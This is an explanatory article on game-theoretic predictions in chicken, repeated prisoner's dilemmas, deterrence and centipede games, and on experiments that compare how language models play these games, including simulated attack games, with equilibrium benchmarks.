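# Whether language model agents play equilibrium strategies in chicken and escalation games

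## What game theory predicts in chicken, repeated games and deterrence

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its first general form in 1944. Within two decades, strategists were using it to reason about nuclear war. Its central task is to work out which combinations of choices self-interested players could settle on, given the rules of their interaction and what each player wants.

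Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recently become players in this sense. Companies deploy them as agents that act on a user's behalf, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) lists traffic, consumer markets, automated bidding and finance among the places where AI agents have begun to interact. Researchers have therefore placed models in the standard games and in simulated international crises, and compared their choices with the theory's predictions. This comparison is complicated because a game can have several solutions, and a model's choices can resemble one of them without the model playing it.

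### One game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road and choose at the same moment whether to swerve or go straight. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if both go straight. Their payoffs (numbers for how much each values an outcome) are as follows, with the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
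|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Kundu and colleagues gave models this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In two of this game's equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver going straight would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and the one swerving would drop from −1 to −10 by going straight. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could then get 1 instead of 0 by going straight.

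There is a third equilibrium, in which the drivers randomise. A mixed strategy means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Swerving then pays −p on average. Going straight pays 1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which comes to 1 − 11p. A driver will leave the matter to chance only if the two options pay the same:

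−p = 1 − 11p, so p = 1/10.

When both drivers go straight with probability 1/10, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and they crash in 1 game out of 100 on average. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would each get if both always swerved.

If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10, the equation becomes −p = 1 − 101p, and p falls to 1/100. Crashes fall proportionally more, to one game in 10,000. The mixed equilibrium therefore gives a testable prediction that players will drive straight less often as crashes become more harmful.

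In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities keep the other player indifferent between its options. So if the crash becomes worse for the first driver alone, the second driver should go straight less often, 1 time in 100, while the first still goes straight 1 time in 10. A player that grew more careful as its own crash got worse would look sensible but miss the equilibrium. Similar indifference arguments give an equilibrium rate of bluffing in games with threats, and an equilibrium rate of giving up in a war of attrition, where both sides accumulate losses until one quits.

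In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

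Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ in the order of the two worst outcomes. A player's worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate while the other defects, and mutual defection is second worst. Chicken reverses this order, so the worst outcome is the crash when neither player swerves. A player of chicken therefore has to predict what the opponent will do, which is unnecessary in a single prisoner's dilemma.

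### Threats, and whether anyone would carry them out

In a sequential version of the game, the second driver sees what the first has done before choosing. Suppose the second driver announces before the start that they will go straight no matter what. If the first driver believes this, their best reply is to swerve, since a payoff of −1 is better than −10. When the first driver swerves, going straight earns the second driver 1. Neither driver gains by changing only their own strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

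This equilibrium rests on an empty threat. If the first driver had gone straight, the second would have had to choose between swerving for −1 and going straight for −10, and would have swerved. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so it doesn't depend on threats a player would not carry out. In a game like this, it can be found by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. The first driver knows that the second will do the opposite of whatever the first has done, so the first goes straight and wins.

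Credibility is the opponent's belief that a threat or promise will be carried out. Threats are hard to make credible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, listed four remedies: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. The standard example of the first is a driver who pulls off the steering wheel in plain view.

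### Why it matters whether the players know the last round

In many experiments the same two players meet repeatedly, and the prediction depends on what they know about when the game ends. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known horizon, the players are told in advance which round is last. Both defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. In the round before, both expect defection to follow whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. In experiments with known endpoints, however, people tend to cooperate for a while and learn to defect earlier as they gain experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

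The argument depends on a known last round, so it does not apply when the horizon is open. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability q, and that both players use the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Under the payoffs above, cooperating forever yields an expected total of 3/(1 − q). Defecting now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + q/(1 − q). Cooperation yields at least as much when q is 1/2 or higher. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, can support cooperation in a similar way.

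But when the horizon is open, permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are countless patterns that mix cooperation and defection. Observing steady cooperation or steady defection therefore doesn't show that players have departed from equilibrium. Game theory gives a sharp prediction only when the players know which round is the last.

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round because the final round has only one equilibrium. It doesn't rule out turn-taking in repeated chicken, where each round has three equilibria. Two drivers who take turns swerving play one of the pure equilibria in every round, so turn-taking is subgame-perfect over any number of rounds. Over an even number of rounds, it gives each driver an average payoff of 0, which is better than randomising.

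### Deterrence as a threshold

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm in response. Compellence means using threats or force to make an opponent act or give something up. Rational deterrence theory is the view that a challenger holds back when the expected loss from challenging exceeds the expected gain. Writing this condition algebraically makes it testable.

Let a challenger gain g if nobody opposes the challenge, lose c if the defender resists, and get 0 by holding back. If the challenger puts the chance of resistance at r, challenging is worth (1 − r)g − rc on average. This is positive only when

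r < g/(g + c).

Suppose a government values a disputed island at 3 and would lose 12 in a fight over it. Seizing the island is worthwhile only if the probability of resistance is below 3/15, or 20%. If the government thinks resistance is 10% likely, its expected payoff from seizing the island is 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5, so it goes ahead. At 30%, the expected payoff is 2.1 − 3.6 = −1.5, so it does not. If the loss from a fight rises to 57, the threshold drops to 5%, and a 10% chance of resistance is enough to deter the government.

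The same formula applies to chicken. Compared with swerving, going straight gains a driver 1 if the other swerves and loses 9 if the other goes straight (−10 instead of −1). The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10, which is also the probability that each driver goes straight in the mixed equilibrium. At that probability, the other driver is indifferent between swerving and going straight.

Several predictions follow:

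- Higher costs deter, so long as the chance of resistance stays the same.
- Credible threats deter, because they push r above the threshold.
- Empty threats that the challenger sees through do not deter, however terrible the threatened punishment. At r = 0 the challenger collects g whatever c may be.
- A bigger prize, or a worse status quo, takes a more likely punishment to offset.

The theory also predicts that a challenger whose threshold is 20% will behave the same whether the chance of resistance is 30% or 60%, since both are above it. An experimenter can hold g and c fixed, vary the stated chance of resistance, and check whether behaviour switches at the threshold. A gradual change, or a switch somewhere else, would count against the simple theory, at least if the player values outcomes according to the stated payoffs.

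The proviso on higher costs matters because a war that is costlier for the challenger is usually costlier for the defender too, which makes resistance less believable. Suppose the cost in the island example rises from 12 to 57 and the challenger, seeing how much the defender would now suffer, lowers its estimate of resistance from 30% to 2%. Challenging is then worth 2.94 − 1.14 = 1.8, so the challenger is no longer deterred.

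In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare objects to classical nuclear strategy, which took chicken as its model and concluded that raising the cost of war always strengthens deterrence. The peaceful outcome, mutual cooperation, is not an equilibrium of chicken. Zagare argues that to explain a long peace, the strategists therefore had to assume that states are rational when others deter them but irrational when they themselves threaten mutual destruction. Zagare also distinguishes capable threats from credible ones. A threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than the status quo. It is credible, in Zagare's stricter sense, if the threatener would rather carry it out than give in.

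A short sequential game illustrates the distinction. A challenger may make a demand, the defender may concede or resist, and after resistance the challenger may back down or fight. We can solve the game by working backward. If fighting is the worst outcome for both, the challenger would back down when resisted, so the defender would resist, and the challenger therefore makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. If the challenger instead prefers war to a humiliating retreat, it would fight when resisted. The defender foresees this and concedes, so the challenger makes the demand. The defender's preferences are the same in both cases, so the challenger's resolve decides the outcome in this game. The simple threshold includes that resolve only indirectly, through r, the challenger's guess at what the defender will do.

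Fear of being attacked can also lead a state to attack first. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) treats American and Soviet leaders as each choosing between waiting and launching an all-out nuclear strike. Waiting is best if the other side waits too, but a state that expects an attack may prefer to strike first. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of enemy attack at which the two options are equally good. With invented payoffs of 0 for no war, −40 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, it is 40%. Weapons that are powerful but easy to destroy on the ground tend to lower the enemy's critical risk, because they make striking first look much better than waiting to be hit. On this analysis a more frightening arsenal can make war more likely, so anyone designing an experiment on deterrence has to settle whether holding back is safe.

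### How a language model becomes a player

Researchers usually describe the game to the model in text. Akata, Schulz and colleagues did this in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They wrote the payoff table as rules, called the two options F and J so that the names would suggest nothing, and asked for a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Each game lasted ten rounds. Before each new round, a program added both players' previous choices and scores to the prompt, which was the model's only record of earlier rounds.

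A model can play against a copy of itself (self-play), a different model, or a fixed-strategy opponent, which is a program that follows one rule. Akata and colleagues used one that defected once and then always cooperated, to test whether a model would cooperate after the other player had defected.

The experimental set-up limits which equilibria a model can reach. Randomising depends on the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word. Akata and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the model returns its most probable answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that this makes a mixed strategy impossible. In self-play, two copies that read identical prompts at temperature 0 make the same move in every round of chicken, so they either both swerve or both crash. They cannot reach either pure equilibrium, in which one swerves and the other drives straight.

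Nash equilibrium may be the wrong benchmark for a model playing a copy of itself, because it assumes that one player can change strategy while the other's stays fixed. Kundu and colleagues doubt that this assumption suits agents that may run on the same model. If one agent's choice is strong evidence of the other's, that agent should expect a payoff of 0 from swerving and −10 from going straight, so it should swerve. Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning, but a model that always swerves against its copy may be following it rather than failing to find the equilibrium.

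Prompts can also reveal the equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told their models that the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma was for both players to defect. They later removed the hint, which made little difference, but playing an equilibrium stated in the prompt does not show that a model can work one out.

A player that goes straight with probability 1/10 will swerve in every round of about 35% of ten-round matches, so ten rounds of swerving provide almost no evidence about whether a player randomises. Kundu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model for its probabilities instead of a single choice. This measures what the model recommends, which may differ from what it does when it has to choose.

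### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Nash distance is how far the observed frequencies of actions lie from the nearest Nash equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compute it from each player's share of each action over a match. For a game with two actions, let a and b be the shares of rounds in which the two players took the first action, and a* and b* the shares at an equilibrium. The distance is

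d = √(2(a − a*)² + 2(b − b*)²),

taken for whichever equilibrium gives the smallest value. In the prisoner's dilemma it runs from 0, when both always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate.

Frequencies leave out the order of play, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a stark example of why that matters in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. At temperature 0, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step. Each showed heads half the time, so the distance from the equilibrium frequencies was exactly 0, but one player won all 50 rounds and the other never adapted. Alternation is not a mixed strategy. *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) explains that randomising in games of pure conflict removes regularities that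 an adversary could anticipate, and strict alternation is highly regular.

The measure is misleading in chicken because it can be low when the drivers are out of equilibrium and high when they are in one. Two drivers who always swerve score only 0.2 because their play is close to the 1-in-10 mixture, although either could gain by going straight. Two drivers who take turns going straight score 0.8, even though they play a pure equilibrium in every round.

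The distance is measured from the equilibria of a single round, but the prompts that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos print refer to "many rounds" and mention no last one. Steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore gets the maximum distance score of 2, even though it could be part of an equilibrium in the repeated game. To tell whether it is, a researcher needs the order of the moves, both players' payoffs, and some idea of what each player would have done if the other had broken the pattern. A fixed-strategy opponent programmed to break the pattern can provide evidence of that response.

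## Whether models swerve, go straight or randomise in chicken

Most language models tested in chicken swerve nearly every time, a few go straight nearly every time, and there is little evidence that any of them randomises at the equilibrium rate.

### Most models rarely go straight

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including ordinary chicken and a high-stakes version with a lower payoff for crashing. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials, most of them ten-round matches. The prompts followed Akata and colleagues' format but also told the models the number of rounds. The temperature was 1 instead of 0, so a model's answers could vary.

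Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed-strategy opponents, with five matches for each combination. The other nine were more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. They faced only fixed-strategy opponents, and only once each. Going by Affonso's list of opponents, each of the nine played about 14 matches of chicken, none of them against another language model. (The paper gives 54,560 trials for the group of sixteen, which is more than the study's total. The counts for individual models add up to 47,969 for that group and 3,937 for the nine, which does give 51,906.)

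Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. Affonso's supplement defines this index as the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option in chicken games, so these models apparently went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. This reading is uncertain because Affonso also puts two games about sending messages in the "risk" category. If the index averages all four games and the message games contributed zeros, the rate in chicken could be as high as 18%.

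Whether a rate below 9% is close to equilibrium depends on the payoffs, which Affonso does not give for either version of chicken. If the payoff for a crash is −10, as in Kundu and colleagues' game, each driver goes straight 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and a model that did so 8% of the time would be close to it. If the payoff is −100, the equilibrium rate is 1%, and the same model would go straight eight times as often as the equilibrium predicts. Affonso also does not report the two versions separately, so we can't tell whether models went straight less often when the crash was worse, as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

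A player can gain by going straight if the opponent does so even slightly less often than at equilibrium. Suppose a crash scores −10 and the opponent goes straight 5% of the time. Swerving then averages −0.05 points and going straight averages 0.45, so a driver who usually swerves gives up nearly half a point a round.

At least 11 of the 16 models that played against other models can't have usually taken turns, although turn-taking is an equilibrium of the repeated game and has a higher payoff than randomising. Two drivers who alternate would each go straight in half the rounds, giving an index of 0.5, or 0.25 if the message games diluted it, and these models scored below 0.09.

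Affonso suggests that models avoid risk because their training penalises extreme outputs. The study does not test this, and the next experiment includes a model that hardly ever swerves.

### When always swerving is the best reply

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, wanted to know which model a company should choose to play a game on its behalf. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each pair played 300 single-round games of chicken.

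Three of the models belonged to IBM's Granite 4.1 family. The 8-billion-parameter version went straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Since IBM made all three and the 8-billion version is the middle one in size, neither developer nor size explains the difference.

The small Granite model that always swerved had the highest score of the ten models, 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 87.3. The 8-billion version, which tended to go straight, came last with 69.6, just behind Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the test, with 69.9. The scores are not a ranking of strategic skill, because a program that always swerved would have tied for first place.

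Swerving did so well because of how the other players behaved, even though both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium. Suppose a crash has a payoff of −10, and three out of ten opponents always go straight while seven always swerve. Swerving then has an average payoff of −0.3, compared with 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 for going straight, so always swerving is the best reply to this pool.

But if every player copied the winner, nobody would go straight, and the first driver to do so would gain. Swerving and going straight are equally good only when one opponent in ten goes straight, which is the mixed equilibrium's rate. A pool of players can reach that rate without anyone randomising if one player in ten always goes straight and nobody knows whom they are facing.

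Mammadli and colleagues do not print their payoffs, but we can still use the scores to compare the pool with equilibrium. If the pool had dared at the equilibrium rate, daring and swerving would have scored about the same, and the three Granite models would have had similar scores. The daring one did much worse, so the pool must have dared more often than the equilibrium rate.

Some scores also vary more than others. The 95% margin of error is 0.3 points for the model that always swerved and 3 points for the one that nearly always dared. A swerving driver gets one of two middling payoffs, and a daring driver gets the best or the worst. Mammadli and colleagues calculated that each matchup needed about 150 repetitions before the number of detectable differences between models levelled off. The nine more capable models in Affonso's study played only one ten-round match against each opponent,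 so small differences between them mean little.

### Why randomising is hard for a language model

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one. It could in principle play a mixed strategy by giving "straight" a probability of 10% and "swerve" 90%. The sampling settings can change these probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so if "straight" has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, it comes up only about 4% of the time at temperature 0.7.

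Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. Mammadli and colleagues set it to 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a model answered directly and gave "dare" a probability of 8%, it would never go straight. This setting may partly explain why some models never went straight.

Reasoning in writing before answering creates a further difficulty for a model. In a mixed equilibrium, both options have the same expected payoff, so there is no good reason to prefer either in a given round. A model that chooses its move by argument is therefore not playing the equilibrium unless some part of the process is effectively random.

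Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that Mistral v0.3, a model that is now very old, correctly identified the equilibrium of matching pennies as 50/50 but did not play it. When asked to play, it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 runs. When Silva told it to play the mixed equilibrium, the figure rose to 81.6%. In rock-paper-scissors it never chose paper, and with the same instruction added it chose scissors 74.6% of the time instead of the equilibrium third.

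The model did better when Silva asked it to choose by writing code. It wrote a line that drew heads or tails with equal probability, which is the equilibrium strategy. Code can do the random drawing, but the model still has to choose the right probabilities. Silva then changed the game so that the opponent won 7 points instead of 1 when both coins showed heads, and kept the model's own payoffs the same. If the model shows heads with probability h, the opponent now gets 7h − (1 − h) from heads and (1 − h) − h from tails. These are equal when h is 1/5, so the model should have shown heads a fifth of the time, but its code still drew heads half the time.

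Chicken requires the same reasoning, because a driver's equilibrium rate of swerving depends on how bad the crash is for the *other* driver. Mistral v0.3 failed at this in a much simpler setting, but it is an old, small model, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models can work out.

### Right frequencies and unpredictable play

A player can choose each option as often as the equilibrium requires and still be easy to beat. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 50 rounds. A win with rock earned 4 points, and any other win earned 3. With these payoffs, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, instead of each a third of the time. An experimenter can therefore distinguish equilibrium play from a habit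 of choosing all three equally often.

The models chose the three moves about equally often, as did the people in the experiment that Zheng and colleagues were replicating. The instructions ranked a win above a tie and a tie above a loss, but didn't give the points. Both groups had to learn the points from the results, so they missed the equilibrium partly because they failed to learn the payoffs.

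The order of the moves was also far from random. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended on whether the model had just won, lost or tied, as it did for 36 of 90 people. After a loss, many models switched to the move their previous one would have beaten, for example from rock to scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did this more than 70% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also matched the models with a simple program that usually makes the same kind of switch after a win. For example, a model that plays rock and loses to paper might switch to scissors while the program switches to rock, so the program wins again. If the model then switches to paper and the program to scissors, the model has played each move equally often and lost every round. The program followed its rule only 80% of the time, but after 50 rounds the models were on average 6.4 wins behind it, while people were 6.4 wins ahead. DeepSeek-R1,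 which reasons at length before answering, was about 20 wins behind.

Against a second program, which usually repeats a winning move, the models did better than people, finishing 4.5 wins ahead compared with 2.0 for people. The models' habit after a loss happens to beat an opponent that repeats its move. Their success therefore depended more on whether a fixed habit suited the opponent than on working out what the opponent was doing. People changed their play more from one program to the other.

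Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar problem in matching pennies. At temperature 0, copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, and at temperature 0.7, pairs of different large models also switched back and forth together. Their overall frequencies were close to 50/50, but the player in the first seat finished up to 64 points ahead over 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage moved to the second seat in 11 of 12 pairings. In 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed, none of the four models even came close to the equilibrium frequencies. All four are older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

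Affonso is more positive and reports that the 25 models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. However, the measures listed for this group of games are how often the players' choices match and how often a model takes its preferred option. Two players alternating in step would match in every round, and two alternating out of step would never match, so an average across pairs could look consistent with the mixed equilibrium even if each pair's play were completely predictable.

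### Being predictable can help in chicken

In chicken, unlike in matching pennies, a player can benefit from being predictable. A reputation for going straight gives opponents a reason to swerve, as visibly throwing away the steering wheel would, while a reputation for swerving encourages them to go straight.

Neither kind of reputation could form in the single rounds described above. But Mammadli and colleagues also ran 300-round matches in which some players were programs that chose which model to use in each round, and several of these programs learned from the results. In these matches the daring Granite model averaged 78.2, up from 69.6, while the small model that always swerved fell from 87.5 to 86.7, so the gap between them shrank by more than half.

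We would expect these changes if the programs had learned to yield to the daring model and to dare against the swerving one. Mammadli and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they warn against comparing scores across different sets of opponents. The programs also tried to save money by using cheaper models, which could have changed how often the Granite models met a daring opponent.

Testing visible commitment directly would require a different experiment, in which one driver cannot swerve, the other knows it, and researchers compare the second driver's choices with those in the ordinary game. An opponent that always goes straight approximates this after a few rounds, but the model has to infer the commitment from past moves and may suspect that it will end. In both cases, a model that swerves regardless of its opponent would appear to respond perfectly. Pairing the model with a driver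 who is certain to swerve would be more revealing, because the best reply is then to go straight.

### When copies meet

A strong habit of swerving or going straight is a bigger problem when both drivers share it. Suppose two copies of a model each independently go straight with probability p. They crash with probability p², both swerve with probability (1 − p)², and reach a pure equilibrium, in which exactly one swerves, with probability 2p(1 − p). This last probability is at most 1/2, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

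If the daring Granite model played a copy of itself as it played the others, each copy would dare with probability 0.96. They would crash in about 92% of rounds and reach a pure equilibrium, where one dares and the other swerves, in fewer than 8%. Two copies of a version that never dares would both swerve every time, which, like crashing, is not an equilibrium.

Daring is the worse of the two failures. If a crash has a payoff of −10 and both copies go straight with probability p, each copy's average payoff is −10p², because the gains and losses from one-sided yielding cancel out. The daring copies average −9.2 and the swerving copies average 0, the highest payoff any shared probability can give.

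Copies of a model can settle who yields only if something distinguishes them, such as being called Player A and Player B. Some evidence that models use such labels comes from battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that in 11 of 12 pairings of different models, the players settled mostly or entirely on the option Player A preferred, even though Player B could see that the other option gave it a higher payoff. Player A's preferred option was also listed first, so the models may have been following the order of the options instead. The equivalent convention in chicken would be for Player A to go straight and Player B to swerve.

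Labels don't always help players match. At temperature 0, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B in the same game kept switching between the options out of step, so they did not match in any of the 50 rounds and earned nothing.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) let copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, talk before playing chicken. They asked both players to aim for a pure equilibrium, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The players seldom reached one, even after several rounds of discussion, although their messages were coherent and generally proposed sensible outcomes. Further training on the games didn't fully solve the problem.

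This is less surprising given that a driver who announces "I will go straight" can still swerve, unlike one who has thrown away the steering wheel. Announcements also don't settle who will yield if both drivers say they will go straight or both offer to swerve.

Huh and Mohapatra got the players to reach a pure equilibrium every time by adding a third model that could adjust the rules, and training it as well as the players. The third model could insert statements into the players' instructions and change the number of rounds of discussion, but not the payoffs. It made only minimal changes to the rules. Without that training, the third model did not help enough. With the new rules and two rounds of discussion, trained players also succeeded with partners from separate training runs, and even with untrained ones, so they are unlikely to have merely learned a private convention with one partner.

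The same difficulty appeared in a war of attrition, which resembles a slow game of chicken. In each round, both players pay a cost and decide whether to continue or surrender, and the one who outlasts the other wins a prize. Huh and Mohapatra set the prize at 5 and the first round's cost at 2, then halved the cost each round after that. A player's total cost could therefore never exceed 4, so winning was worthwhile however long it took. The worst outcome was for both to surrender at once, since both had paid and neither won. Untrained copies of Gemma did this in a notable share of games, especially near the end, even though they could talk to each other. After training, simultaneous surrenders disappeared and more games ended with only one player surrendering.

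## Whether models reason backward from a known last round

Many language models stop cooperating when they know a game is about to end. There is much less evidence that they reason back from the last round to the first, as backward induction requires.

### Working backward one round at a time

Two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In round 10, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. In round 9, both know they will get 1 in the next round whatever they do now. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change which choice is better, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, with 2 added to each payoff in round 8 and 9 added in round 1. Each player finishes with 10 points,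 but would have had 30 if both had always cooperated.

Defecting in round 10 is best against any opponent. Defecting in round 9 is best only if it won't change what the opponent does in round 10, and defecting in each earlier round requires another such assumption. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player gets 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting, 30 by defecting from round 9 onward, and 14 by defecting from the start. A player who expects tit-for-tat should therefore defect only in the last round.

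In the centipede game, players move in turn, and at each move a player either takes, which ends the game, or passes. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used this version:

| Move | Who decides | A's payoff if that player takes | B's payoff if that player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
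| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

At move 6, B earns more by taking 180 than by passing, which gives both players nothing in one variant and an even split in another. A foresees this and takes at move 5, to get 150 instead of 60. B therefore takes at move 4, to get 120 instead of 50, and so on back to move 1, where A takes 30 because waiting would bring only 20. The players end up with 30 and 10, a third of what each would have had if A had taken at move 3.

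### Why rational players may cooperate for a while

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain earns 5 where nobody enters, 2 where it shares the market with an entrant, and 0 where it starts a price war. A price war in the last town can't deter anyone, so the chain shares the market there. The competitor in the nineteenth town therefore knows that a price war would be pointless there too. By backward induction, all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40.

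But if price wars in the first two towns scared off the other 18 competitors, the chain would earn 90. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but still preferred to fight the early entrants. This conflict became known as the chain-store paradox.

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be rational until near the end if players are unsure of each other's type. In a simplified version, suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability t and otherwise always defects. A player who cooperates until the opponent defects, and defects in round 10 regardless, gets 32 against tit-for-tat and 9 against the constant defector. A player who always defects gets 14 and 10, respectively. Cooperating at first is therefore better if 18t > 1 − t, or t > 1/19.

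A selfish opponent who knows this can profit by imitating tit-for-tat, so two selfish players may cooperate for most of the game. With two rounds left, cooperation requires t > 1/3 by the same comparison, so it becomes harder to justify as the end approaches.

Similar doubts can justify passing in the centipede game. A should pass at move 1 if the chance that B will pass too is above 1/7, and at move 3 if that chance is above 5/11. Cooperating for most of a game with a known end can therefore be rational. The last round is the only one in which a selfish player has to defect whatever they believe about the opponent.

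### Known and unknown endings in an attack game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether knowing the last round changes what models do. In each period, two copies of a model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of giving them points. Attacking alone was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. This is the payoff order of the prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken, in which mutual attack would be worst.

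No game lasted more than ten periods, but Chupilkin told the agents about this limit in only one condition. In the other three, Chupilkin told them only that the number of periods was unknown. One of those three added a third agent, and another let the two agents exchange messages, which made war less common. Four models each played 20 games per condition, 320 in total. The percentages below are the shares of games that ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

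| Model | Two agents, unknown end | Two agents, known end | Three agents, unknown end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 100% | 81% |

Chupilkin attributes the rise in the share of games ending in war, from 65% to 100%, to backward induction. However, Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 additional wars. GPT-5 went to war in 19 of its 20 games with an unknown end, so it could add at most one.

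Complete unravelling from a known end would produce war in period 1. Sixty of the 80 wars with a known end began then, but 51 wars also began in period 1 when the end was unknown. The known end therefore added only nine immediate wars, along with 19 later ones. Chupilkin's average of 1.7 peaceful periods before war implies that the 18 wars between periods 3 and 9 began in period 8 on average, so the agents in those games cooperated until the end was fairly near.

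One attacker is enough to start a war, so a war does not show that both agents reasoned backward. In 28 of the 80 games with a known last round, one agent started a war while the other was still doing nothing. Overall, 132 of 160 agents attacked when they knew which round was last, compared with 79 of 160 when they did not.

Counting wars also complicates the comparison between two and three agents, because a third agent adds another chance of an attack. If copies of each model attacked independently, and as readily as they did in pairs, adding a third agent would raise the overall war rate from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate was 81%, and most of the remaining difference came from Sonnet. The agents also mentioned precaution and pre-emption somewhat more often in their explanations when there were three players.

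When agents don't know which round will be the last, both peace and war can be equilibria. An agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too, so mutual attack is always an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is another if the agents expect the game to last long enough. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, an attack ends all further earnings, and each peaceful period leads to another with probability q. Lasting restraint then earns an expected 3/(1 − q), while attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5, so restraint is at least as good if q is at least 2/5. In the two-agent games, Sonnet's unbroken peace and GPT-5's almost constant war could therefore both be equilibrium play.

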